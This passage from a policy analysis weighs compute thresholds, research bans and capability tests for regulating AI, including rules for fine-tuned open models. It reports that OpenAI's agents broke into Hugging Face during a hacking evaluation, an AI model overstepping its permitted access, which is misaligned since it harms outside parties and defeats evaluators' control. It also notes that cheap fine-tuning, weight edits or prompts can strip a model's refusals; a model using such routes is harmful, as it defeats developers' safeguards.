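A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, confirms that nearly all AI research would be made public immediately, including algorithms, code and experiments. Model weights and much of the training data would remain secret. Companies would do their research in special data centres under American and Chinese supervision. Anyone could buy computing time there and study the latest models with the same access as the companies' researchers.

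To keep the weights from leaking, the data centres would send out no more than about 1 megabyte a second. At that rate, sending a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take almost eight days even if it used the whole connection. But a description of a new algorithm could be sent in a moment. Everything sent would also go into a public record, so an attempt to send out a model would be difficult to hide.

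Governments can restrict research even if it is published. Under Plan A, American and Chinese regulators would limit how fast companies improve their algorithms, and could ban particular ones. Most of the permitted progress would come from larger training runs, which governments can measure more easily. The plan's main defence against leaks is to prevent dangerous algorithms from being invented. An early version of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* describes bans on "egregiously dangerous research directions". The project later removed that passage because it considered the criticism being answered too ambiguous, but the plan still limits algorithmic progress.

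The case for openness is that governments will regulate badly if only company employees can see the evidence. Outside researchers could check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether a regulator's ban is justified. Publication would also weaken companies' motive to race, because a company would gain little from a new algorithm that its competitors received at the same time. The supplement gives the example of a new design that learns from less data but is also easier to understand. Regulators under Plan A could weigh the benefit against the risk and allow it, whereas under MIRI's draft it would probably count as restricted research because it makes training more efficient.

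The drawback is that secret projects would learn most of the new methods. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak: 67% with full publication, 47% if auditors released only edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside the secure data centres. If these shares apply to progress on a logarithmic scale and supervised companies improve their methods threefold a year, outsiders' methods would improve by factors of about 2.1, 1.7 and 1.2 a year. Regulators would still need to lower a limit aimed at outsiders somewhat under the strictest option, and by much more under full publication unless they also slowed the companies down.

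In a discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the project explains that less transparent versions would also fit the plan, but admits that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to organise than tradable quotas of the kind it proposes elsewhere. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calls full publication "a very tall order" because the most valuable companies in the world would have to give up their trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The essay says governments will probably settle for a more limited system of outside audits.

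The AI Futures Project considers poor regulation a greater danger than secret projects. MIRI has the opposite priorities, partly because it takes seriously the chance that a new approach could make compute limits useless. One commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks such leaps are rare at levels of compute far below the frontier. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support this, since the largest gains they found depended on scale. But their evidence comes from methods people have tried, and one exception could be enough to defeat a compute limit. Publishing all research looks reckless if such an exception is likely, but if it is very unlikely, MIRI's restrictions give up a great deal of useful work for little extra safety.

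### Costs and vague boundaries

MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It hopes the ban will do negligible damage outside AI, but expects it to be fairly broad within AI. The exemption for applied research would protect many uses, but exempt and banned research can use the same methods. A technique that helps a small model learn from scarce medical data might also help a chatbot learn from less text. The restrictions on chips could have even wider effects. MIRI notes that some processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips, so a ban on better manufacturing would be hard to confine to AI.

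The draft's research restrictions are also much vaguer than its compute limits. They cover research that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, and the draft gives no number for either. MIRI defends the numerical caps on training by saying they avoid disputes over the meaning of words. Article VIII would be open to such disputes, and people who guess wrong about what it covers could face criminal penalties.

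Under MIRI's plan, the Research Controls division would explain the boundaries, answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions as the field changed. That would help a university with a legal department more than an amateur who does not know that a discovery is sensitive. A numerical guideline might help, such as restricting any method that cuts the compute needed by more than a certain percentage. But a developer would often have to do the research to find out whether a method exceeded that percentage, and many smaller gains could add up to a large one.

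Governments and scientists have restricted knowledge before, but few of these precedents show that a ban this broad would work. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have decided it. The United States also used arms-export rules to restrict encryption until 1996. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Their example suggests that a narrow ban scientists support may be easier to maintain than a wide one imposed on them.

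MIRI also addresses the fear that tracking researchers and chips would strengthen authoritarian governments. It replies that superintelligence could give one to ten people unprecedented power, and that governments could limit abuse through narrow legal powers and shared control. This is a good reason to prefer the agreement if superintelligence is near and a ban would stop it. It is less persuasive to someone who doubts either point, because the new surveillance powers would exist either way.

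### Secret research and research by AI

Enforcement would rely mainly on people. Each government would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations and protect whistleblowers. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could plausibly keep track of a group that size.

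Many more people might discover something useful. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and MIRI estimates that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. The draft agreement acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without attracting attention, but argues that laws, social pressure and the loss of funding would greatly hamper them. That seems right for research that needs many experts and large experiments. It is much less reassuring about a single good idea, which nobody can take back once it has spread.

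AI systems that do research themselves pose a more serious problem for the plan. If a copy of an AI model can do the work of a skilled researcher, governments can no longer enforce the ban by tracking a few thousand people. They would have to know what people ask their AI systems to do. MIRI accepts that widespread automated research would make the restrictions harder to verify. In August 2025 it thought existing models were not clearly able to contribute substantially to superintelligence. AI systems have since taken on more of the research that makes training more efficient, so MIRI's judgement is less reassuring now.

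MIRI proposes stopping early, before anyone trains a model that could do such research well. Governments could then concentrate on checking whether chips were training new models, which is much easier than checking what existing models are doing. Timing is especially important for open-weight models. If people can download a model capable of improving AI methods and run it at home, governments will have to monitor home computers to enforce the research ban, which is what MIRI proposed the ban to avoid.

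## How fine-tuning and existing open models are counted

Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model builds on training that another developer has already done. A law with a compute threshold has to settle whether that earlier training counts, and the answer can matter more than the threshold itself. If the threshold is T, the two simplest rules are:

Cumulative counting: the threshold applies if C_original + C_new > T

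Marginal counting: the threshold applies if C_new > T

C_original is the compute of the original training and C_new is the compute of the fine-tuning.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A ban that started at 10^24 FLOP and counted compute cumulatively, adding fine-tuning to the original training, would prohibit any fine-tuning of it from the first day, without governments having to lower the limit. Under marginal counting, which includes only the new compute, the same ban would allow anyone to fine-tune it with up to 10^24 FLOP.

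Hobbyists use far less compute than the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI proposes to start monitoring. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8, or about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, which is about 1/2,000 of that threshold. One RTX 4090 could do it in about seven and a half hours at the speed Schultheis and Alistarh measured.

### Four cases under both rules

The following cases use round numbers and the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D.

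- A hobbyist does the fine-tuning just described. The original developer trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- A start-up takes an open model with 70 billion parameters, also trained on 15 trillion tokens (6.3 × 10^24 FLOP), and continues its training on 100 billion tokens of legal text. This adds 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP and would cost roughly $40,000, if MIRI is right that 10^24 costs about $1 million.
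- A university trains a model with 3 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.
- A small company distils the 70-billion-parameter model into one with 4 billion parameters, which it trains on 200 billion tokens of the larger model's output. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

The table shows how many years a ban threshold starting at 10^24 FLOP would take to reach each case if it fell threefold or sixfold a year. The cumulative total for the distilled model includes the teacher's training, which a law might not count.

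| Case | New training (FLOP) | Marginal: years at 3× / 6× | Cumulative total (FLOP) | Cumulative: years at 3× / 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's fine-tune | 4.8 × 10^18 | 11.1 / 6.8 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 0.3 / 0.2 |
| Start-up's continued training | 4.2 × 10^22 | 2.9 / 1.8 | 6.3 × 10^24 | First day |
| University's model | 1.8 × 10^22 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 3.7 / 2.2 |
| Distilled model | 4.8 × 10^21 | 4.9 / 3.0 | 6.3 × 10^24 | First day |

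The hobbyist's result is either 11 years or less than four months, depending on the counting rule. No plausible error in the efficiency factor would change that result as much. The rule doesn't affect the university's result, because the university does all its own training.

Under cumulative counting, the university can continue for years, while the hobbyist has to stop within months even though they use almost 4,000 times less compute. The hobbyist ends up with the more capable model, so the cumulative total is the better guide to what the finished model can do. But nearly all of that capability was there before the fine-tuning, and anyone can still download the original model. Stopping the hobbyist therefore prevents very little, unless the fine-tuning adds something dangerous that the original lacked.

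Cumulative counting would also reach very small models, because developers now train them on so much text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Under a cumulative ban that started at 10^24 FLOP, fine-tuning this model would become illegal after 1.9 years if the threshold fell by a factor of 3 each year, or after 1.1 years if it fell by a factor of 6.

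For the distilled model, the total depends on what the law counts as training. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the teacher needs 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP to generate the 200 billion tokens, almost six times what the student's training takes. If the company keeps only the best tenth of the teacher's output, generating enough text takes 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator could defend any total from 4.8 × 10^21 to more than 6 × 10^24 FLOP, over a thousandfold range.

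### The European one-third test

In its guidelines on European AI law, the European Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Someone who modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes legally responsible for the result, as its "provider", only if the modification changes the model significantly. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

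The Commission chose a relative test because the same additional text takes more compute to learn in a larger model. If the fine-tuning updates every parameter, N is the same before and after, and the test reduces to a comparison of tokens:

6 × N × D_new > (6 × N × D_original) / 3

D_new > D_original / 3

The hobbyist and the start-up would each have to train on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to take on a provider's duties, but the hobbyist uses 100 million and the start-up 100 billion. The university's model and the distilled one are below 10^23 FLOP and would normally not count as general-purpose models. None of the four developers would have any duties as a provider.

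A modifier's duties can depend on whether the original developer discloses its training compute. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. The start-up's original model is below 10^25 FLOP, so the lower figure would normally apply. The 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP used for the modification would then make the start-up a provider, although with full information that amount would be only a fiftieth of the threshold.

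Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying an existing model has fairly light duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they have to document only the modification and the new training data, not the whole model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new data. If they release the model under a free and open-source licence, they can usually skip the technical documentation. The duties are much heavier if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, because the modified model is then classed the same way, and its provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

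The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24. The Commission counts both as training for one model, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold for systemic risk. If an outside company downloaded the same model and added the same 2 × 10^24, only 22% of the original compute, it would not become a provider, even though its model could be just as capable and risky.

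An earlier draft of the guidelines would have narrowed this gap. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*, a modifier could also have taken on the systemic-risk duties if it knew that the original and new compute together exceeded 10^25. In the final guidelines, the section on modifiers mentions only original models that already have systemic-risk status. However, under an annex, providers are to count the compute used to produce any existing weights they build on. A modifier that passes the one-third test might therefore still have to add the original compute to its own, though this is less clear in the final guidelines than in the draft.

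Under the annex, a provider that uses distillation need not count the compute used to train the teacher model when working out whether its own model poses systemic risk. It must count the compute used to generate synthetic text, including text it later discards, unless the text is publicly available, since such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A company near the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing the synthetic text. Merging the weights of several models takes almost no compute, but the provider must count the compute used to train all of them.

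A modifier's deadline depends more on when the model was changed than on when it was released. Developers of models released in Europe before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that anyone who has significantly changed such a model since August 2025 already has a provider's duties for the change. A modifier could therefore have to comply up to two years before the original developer.

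Lowering the European thresholds would do little to extend the rules to people who fine-tune open models. If the Commission cut the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, gpt-oss-120B would be above it, but an outsider could still use up to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune the model before becoming a provider. Only the figures substituted when a model's training compute is undisclosed would fall with the thresholds. If the lower of these figures fell threefold a year, it would take eight years to reach the amount of compute a hobbyist uses, or about five years if it fell sixfold a year.

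The Commission raised the threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 after a public consultation, because several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic groups and non-profits that trained them only for research. It considered these models unrepresentative of what the law should cover. A constant-capability threshold would instead fall and cover more university models each year.

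### California's rules for modified models

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model, so a company that improves its own models counts compute cumulatively. But the law's duties apply only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. A start-up that used 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not be covered.

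SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. In its final version, someone who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The threshold for the original model was 10^26 operations and $100 million, so the ratio of the compute thresholds was close to the European one-third. A copy fine-tuned below the threshold was a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it would not cause catastrophic harm. Hobbyists would have been free to fine-tune, but a company might have hesitated to give them a model if it would be responsible for later versions.

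*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, written while the bill was pending, objected that an unelected agency could change the compute threshold for overseeing fine-tuning. If the agency lowered it, the paper warned, even small teams might have to hire auditors to check compliance with an ambiguous standard. Based on compute alone, this danger was remote. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would have taken 14 years to fall to a hobbyist's level if it were divided by three each year, and almost nine years if it were divided by six. The final bill largely removed the danger, since the agency could adjust the compute figure but not the $10 million minimum cost. That minimum protects hobbyists however far the compute threshold falls, but it also exempts dangerous modifications that cost less than $10 million.

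Both laws in force set their thresholds far above the limits that campaigners want. One commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds suggests that legislators based the existing figures on political feasibility rather than safety analysis, and MIRI agrees. Political feasibility may also explain why neither law counts the compute used to train the original model against people who fine-tune it. A rule that did so would affect thousands of developers who had never trained a large model.

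### MIRI's rule for models that already exist

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts only new training compute for models made before the agreement. Any further training of such a model counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it, and the ban on post-training starts at 10^23 FLOP. Without this definition, a developer could call a large continuation run pre-training and use the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP.

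Cumulative counting would be hard to enforce on existing models. MIRI counts between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights that nobody can recall. Governments could still prevent large modifications, because these need many chips for a long time. But cumulative counting would make every small change to these models illegal, including changes that take a few hours on a home computer and that no inspector would see.

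The start-up's run of 4.2 × 10^22 would be legal at first, but inspectors would have to approve it. If the threshold for the post-training ban fell threefold a year, a run of that size would be banned after nine and a half months, or after about six months if it fell sixfold. The distilled model is just below the monitoring threshold, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which probably excludes generating text with the teacher model. The monitoring threshold would fall to the distilled model's level in eight months at the threefold rate, or five at the sixfold rate. The hobbyist's run would not be monitored for seven years at the threefold rate, or a little over four at the sixfold rate.

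Marginal counting gives developers a reason to split their training into smaller runs. Under MIRI's draft, a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and neither the definitions nor the article on training has a rule for adding successive runs together. A group with 16 H100s could complete ten runs of just under 10^22 FLOP in about ten weeks at full rated speed, adding almost 10^23 FLOP to an old model without reporting anything. Inspectors who found out would probably treat this as a single run, but the text should make that explicit. Counting all the training a model has received since the agreement took effect would close the gap while still excluding the original compute. It would also require hobbyists to keep training records as they pass models to one another, which few do now.

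Counting only the compute added to an existing open model would give developers a way around the limit on new models that lowering the thresholds could not remove. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, but anyone could start from an old one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and add up to 10^23 FLOP. If governments later cut the limit on new models to 10^22 FLOP, the old ones would still be available. For many purposes, the best model a small developer could lawfully produce would be a modified version of one released before the agreement, so the date the ban took effect would matter more than how fast the limit fell.

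### What a small amount of training can change

Modifying a model can raise risk by making it more capable or by removing its developer's safeguards. Compute limits are much better suited to the first danger, because teaching a model a large body of new knowledge or skill usually takes a lot of training. Removing its refusals takes very little, since the abilities are already there and the training only has to change whether the model uses them.

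Suppose 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each are enough to stop an 8-billion-parameter model from refusing dangerous requests. Training on them requires 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, which takes about two minutes on an RTX 4090. A fine-tuning limit that started at 10^23 FLOP would take almost 14 years to fall that far if it were divided by 3 each year, or eight and a half years if divided by 6. By then it would also prohibit training a 20-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, a run the size of a student exercise. Even this limit would not stop people from editing the weights directly or using prompts that bypass the refusals, since neither requires training.

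The formula for a falling limit also fits fine-tuning poorly. It follows the compute needed to reach a capability from scratch, but the compute needed to reach it from an existing model depends on how close that model is. If a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods and the best open model took 5 × 10^24, the remaining gap is fourfold. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that enhancements after pre-training were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For the open model, 1% of training compute is 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within MIRI's post-training limit.

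The example probably exaggerates the danger, because developers such as OpenAI have already done much of this post-training before they release a model, and later developers can't get the same gain again. A fixed limit on fine-tuning could be safe for years if the best open model is far from a dangerous capability, but if that model is close enough, almost any limit above zero could be too high. The most important factor is therefore how capable a model is when its developer releases the weights.

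Restricting releases only helps until others can train an equivalent model. In a comment on open weights, MIRI (2024) expected more and more people to be able to train their own models as hardware and algorithms improved. Withholding the weights could keep a capability from hobbyists for years if it stays expensive to reproduce, but for a much shorter time if a small company can soon reproduce it.

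### Would early proposals have outlawed existing models?

In a January 2024 essay reposted by the newsletter Ben's Bites (2024), the blogger 1a3orn argued that several AI safety groups had already proposed rules that would have banned open models in use at the time. 1a3orn rejects as false the common reassurance that such groups only want to restrict a handful of future models, and lists examples that vary in strength.

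The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, suggested to the US government that "powerful AI systems" might include any trained with about 10^23 FLOP, any with 80 billion parameters, or any scoring above 70% on a general knowledge test called MMLU. It was an early proposal for a falling threshold, because the compute figure would have been updated to account for better algorithms. 1a3orn says the rule would have banned Meta's Llama 2. The compute figures partly support this. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and the 13-billion version 1.6 × 10^23, both above the threshold. The 7-billion version took 8.4 × 10^22, which is below the initial threshold, but it would have exceeded the threshold after about two months if the threshold fell threefold a year.

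It is less clear whether the rule amounted to a ban. 1a3orn writes that the proposed requirements would in effect have prevented open release, but does not list them. The example shows only that the proposal would have regulated most versions of Llama 2. A paper from The Future Society, a think tank, is better evidence. By 1a3orn's account, its proposal would have required developers of models above 10^23 FLOP to be able to withdraw them after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

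1a3orn also cites the Center for AI Policy, which said in an interview that models trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or scoring above 85% on MMLU, would be too risky to release openly. The compute limit would have covered Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates that took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The group's model bill later that year set its permit threshold more than 30 times higher, so the example was fair when 1a3orn wrote but doesn't reflect the group's later position. PauseAI's own proposal includes another item on the list, required approval for training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters.

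Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty, which 1a3orn's essay leaves out, is the clearest case. It covers possession as well as training, so, read literally, it would have made it illegal to keep a copy of Falcon 180B, which was already free to download. Most of the proposals the essay does cite would have stopped developers from releasing such models if the rules had come into force earlier. That is a serious restriction, but it is different from criminalizing people who already have a copy.

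Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Pistillo and colleagues, reply that the thresholds are meant to spare small companies, universities and individual researchers. An article in IEEE Spectrum raises concerns about how regulation will affect open development, but accepts that the European and American thresholds were aimed at future models and that few existing ones would meet them.

This is a good answer about the laws that governments have passed, but a poor one about the proposals on 1a3orn's list, which set thresholds 100 to 1,000 times lower. It has also weakened, because Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the European threshold months after the essay appeared. An open model above that threshold loses its exemption from the documentation duties, though its developer may still release it.

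Another reply is that restricting a model already in use can be worthwhile if the next version might be dangerous and could not be withdrawn after release. MIRI's case for setting its ban below existing models depends on this argument. 1a3orn rejects it, partly because a ban would help a few companies monopolise the technology, and partly because open models have become important for safety research, which outsiders cannot do as well through a company's servers. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close may accept both drawbacks. But the disagreement is then about how near the danger is, and groups that want limits at 10^23 or 10^24 should not tell people who use open models that the rules will not affect them.

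## Capability tests, size tests and thresholds that rise with the frontier

A compute threshold lowered far enough to cover a dangerous small model also covers every harmless model trained with as much compute. Lawmakers could instead test what a model can do, regulate only the most advanced models of the day, or regulate only large companies. As training becomes more efficient, these options would have very different effects on small open models.

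Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute today and g is 10, so that in three years it takes 10^23. A start-up with revenue of $2 million a year then uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that has the capability, and releases the weights. A university uses the same compute but older methods, and its model falls well short of the capability. The table shows what would happen to the two models under rules that regulators set today. The frontier-relative threshold rises fourfold a year, in line with the recent growth of the largest training runs.

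| Rule | Line after three years | Start-up's dangerous model | University's harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
| Constant-capability threshold | 10^23 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| Capability threshold | The same test as today | Covered, if someone tests it | Not covered, but may need a test |
| Frontier-relative threshold | 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered |
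| Revenue test | $500 million a year | Not covered | Not covered |

### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold needs a named danger, tests for abilities that could create it, and a cutoff score. AI companies already use such thresholds in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Most of these companies describe a level of ability that would pose a severe risk and check their models' test results against it. A law could work the same way. If a model reached the cutoff, its developer might have to secure the weights, add safeguards or hold back the release.

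Efficiency gains do not make a capability threshold outdated, because the pass mark is the same however much compute a model took to train. A small model comes under the rules as soon as it passes the test, and governments do not have to vote to lower the threshold.

A capability test could bring hobbyists under the rules even if they do little training. If an open model already passes the test, a fine-tuned copy will usually pass too, even if the fine-tuning took only 5 × 10^18 FLOP. The law could therefore cover thousands of modified copies unless it exempted small changes, as the European Commission's one-third test does.

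For hacking, this could happen soon. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* cites the company's Claude Mythos Preview as evidence of the danger. The model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, Niels Provos (2026) reports similar findings from the open-weight model GLM 5.1. He also used its successor, GLM 5.2, to break out of QEMU, a program that runs a virtual computer inside a real one. The attack used a component that QEMU provides for teaching, so it shows less than an attack on a working system would. But a test based only on whether a model can find serious flaws would probably catch open models that people have already downloaded.

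Provos got these results with software that guides a model through the job, from forming a hypothesis to running and checking the attack. A test result therefore depends on the tools the tester gives the model. A model that fails at release may pass a year later with better software, and by then nobody can recall the weights. Pilz and colleagues also warn that people may discover some dangerous abilities only after a model is widely available.

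Good tests can be slow and expensive. Testing for biological weapons risk means finding out whether a model helps people do laboratory work, which a written exam cannot show. Provos cites a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Of those who could use leading AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might do better. A careful regulator would want evidence of this quality, which no hobbyist could produce.

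A regulator could reduce the burden by testing only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which is how Heim and Koessler would use compute thresholds. But this threshold would also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If it stayed at 10^25 FLOP, it would miss the start-up's model in the example. Once a leading model had passed the test, the regulator could estimate how much compute others would need to match it and lower the threshold accordingly. Lowering a threshold for testing seems much easier to justify than lowering one for a ban, because a harmless model above the testing threshold has to take a test but remains legal.

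Capability tests come too late to enforce a ban on training. By the time there is a model to test, the developer has already trained it, and someone could steal or leak the weights. Inspectors could test unfinished versions during a long run and stop it at the first bad result, but an ability might appear between two tests, and a small run may last only days. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability, according to METR's investigation that August. Capability tests therefore suit rules about releasing a model better than rules about training one. A ban on capabilities, such as ControlAI's, still needs some measure that developers know before training starts.

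### Anthropic's proposal and Provos's objection

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules that could block the release of a dangerous model but would not require permission to train one. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

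These companies would have to assess four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it. If a company failed to publish a required report, or an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the company's safeguards, a government agency could seek fines or stop the company from releasing further models. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court to use these powers, to prevent abuse.

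The framework has no separate exemption for open-weight models, fine-tuning or universities. Small developers are exempt because they don't meet the financial condition.

Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less compute over time, and writes that it "may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities". Under its framework, an agency would review the conditions at least once a year. The framework does not describe the capability test and leaves unclear whether it would replace the compute threshold or operate alongside it.

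The effect on small open models depends mainly on whether the financial condition would remain, which the framework also leaves open. If it did, the start-up in the example would have no duties even though its model passed the test, and the change would mainly bring in smaller models from large companies. If the financial condition were dropped too, the rules could cover anyone who released a sufficiently capable model.

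Provos describes the passage as a proposal to replace the compute threshold, and The Decoder also reads it as an eventual shift to capability-based rules, but Anthropic's wording is more tentative. Provos objects that under this plan "the perimeter expands by design", because more models would pass the test as training became cheaper. He is right that the rules would cover more models, but how many more depends on the financial condition.

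He also argues that the plan would protect Anthropic from competition. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, evaluations and lawyers, and the law would force its rivals to do the same. A start-up could experiment freely while it was small but would come under the rules once it became a serious competitor. The spending condition could cover a company that had not yet earned anything.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered Provos directly. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, had earlier told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting" the financial threshold. WIRED pointed out that a few start-ups arguably could, since building a competitive model now costs billions of dollars. But a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford an outside evaluator, and the framework does not require the evaluator's approval before each release.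 The cost of compliance therefore seems a weak objection to the plan as written, though it would be much stronger if the financial condition were dropped.

Provos's point about foreign open models is harder to answer. Under the current conditions, two equally capable models could face different rules because only one came from a company above the financial threshold. A capability test could end this inconsistency only if it also covered open models from abroad, such as GLM 5.2 or the Chinese model Kimi K3. The US government could stop American companies from hosting or selling these models, but it could not recall existing copies or prevent downloads in other countries, so attackers would still have access after law-abiding users lost it.

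Defenders would also lose a useful tool. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safeguards on commercial models blocked the analysis, according to Provos. The company instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events within hours.

Provos would focus on obstacles that attackers face whichever model they use. For example, a computer that blocks unapproved outgoing connections can stop an intruder from downloading the software for the next stage of an attack. Anthropic also recommends measures that do not depend on where a model comes from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Provos complains that Anthropic lists these measures only as priorities, while its rules for developers include thresholds, evaluators and penalties. Once a capability has spread, governments have little to rely on except such measures, so it matters how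 much time they have to prepare.

### Watching the frontier first

Pilz and colleagues model how much warning society gets before a dangerous capability spreads. They divide developers into large investors in compute, smaller companies, and individuals or academics with very little to spend. For simplicity, they assume that each group's spending stays constant, all groups can use the same methods and chips, and nobody can use a model trained by someone else.

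The performance effect also improves the leading developers' models, so these developers tend to discover new capabilities first and can stay ahead while the access effect spreads older capabilities to developers with less money. Pilz and colleagues measure investment in dollars, which also accounts for falling chip prices, but the same reasoning applies equally to investment measured in FLOP.

Suppose the leaders use 10^26 FLOP, a smaller company 10^24 and an individual 5 × 10^20, and a dangerous capability would take 10^27 with today's methods. At g = 10, the leaders reach it after one year, the company after three and the individual after 6.3. By the time the company gets there, the leaders can train a model that would have taken 10^29 FLOP at the start. The warning time between a leader and a follower is

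t = ln(C_leader / C_follower) / ln(g)

where C_leader and C_follower are the amounts of compute they use. With a hundredfold difference, society has two years' warning at g = 10 and 4.2 years at g = 3. If the leaders also increased their compute fourfold each year, they would reach the capability after about seven and a half months at g = 10, and the warning would grow to 2.4 years.

A regulator that tests leading developers' models can therefore learn what many others will be able to do later. It has only a few companies to watch, and they can afford the tests. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make leading developers share what they find, then use the warning time to prepare. Those developers could use their better models to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models, and could run far more copies than an attacker. Governments could also control laboratory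 equipment needed to make dangerous pathogens.

A better model does not always make defence possible. Even an excellent protein model might not lead to a cure for a toxin designed with the help of a weaker one. Those with the best models can also lose their advantage when further improvement stops being useful, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Some defences would be objectionable in themselves. For example, a government might have to monitor people's private messages to protect them from manipulation by AI.

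The warning time also disappears when a leader releases its weights, because followers no longer have to train their own model. The best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months, so two years of warning is probably too optimistic. Pilz and colleagues would rather have leading developers give selected researchers controlled access than publish the weights.

A frontier-relative threshold is one way to write this priority into law. A regulator might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. The threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, and a developer with a constant compute budget would fall further below it every year. Such a rule would not cover hobbyists, most universities or most small companies.

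A threshold that rises with the frontier can stop covering a dangerous capability, which does not become safer because the leading developers have moved on. Suppose the capability takes as much compute as the threshold when the rule begins. If the compute it needs falls tenfold a year (g = 10) and the threshold rises fourfold a year, the capability takes 1/40 of the threshold after one year and 1/1,600 after two. The rule would cover the first model with the capability but not later ones, which are more likely to come from developers with few resources for safety. A fixed compute threshold has the same weakness, though the gap grows more slowly.

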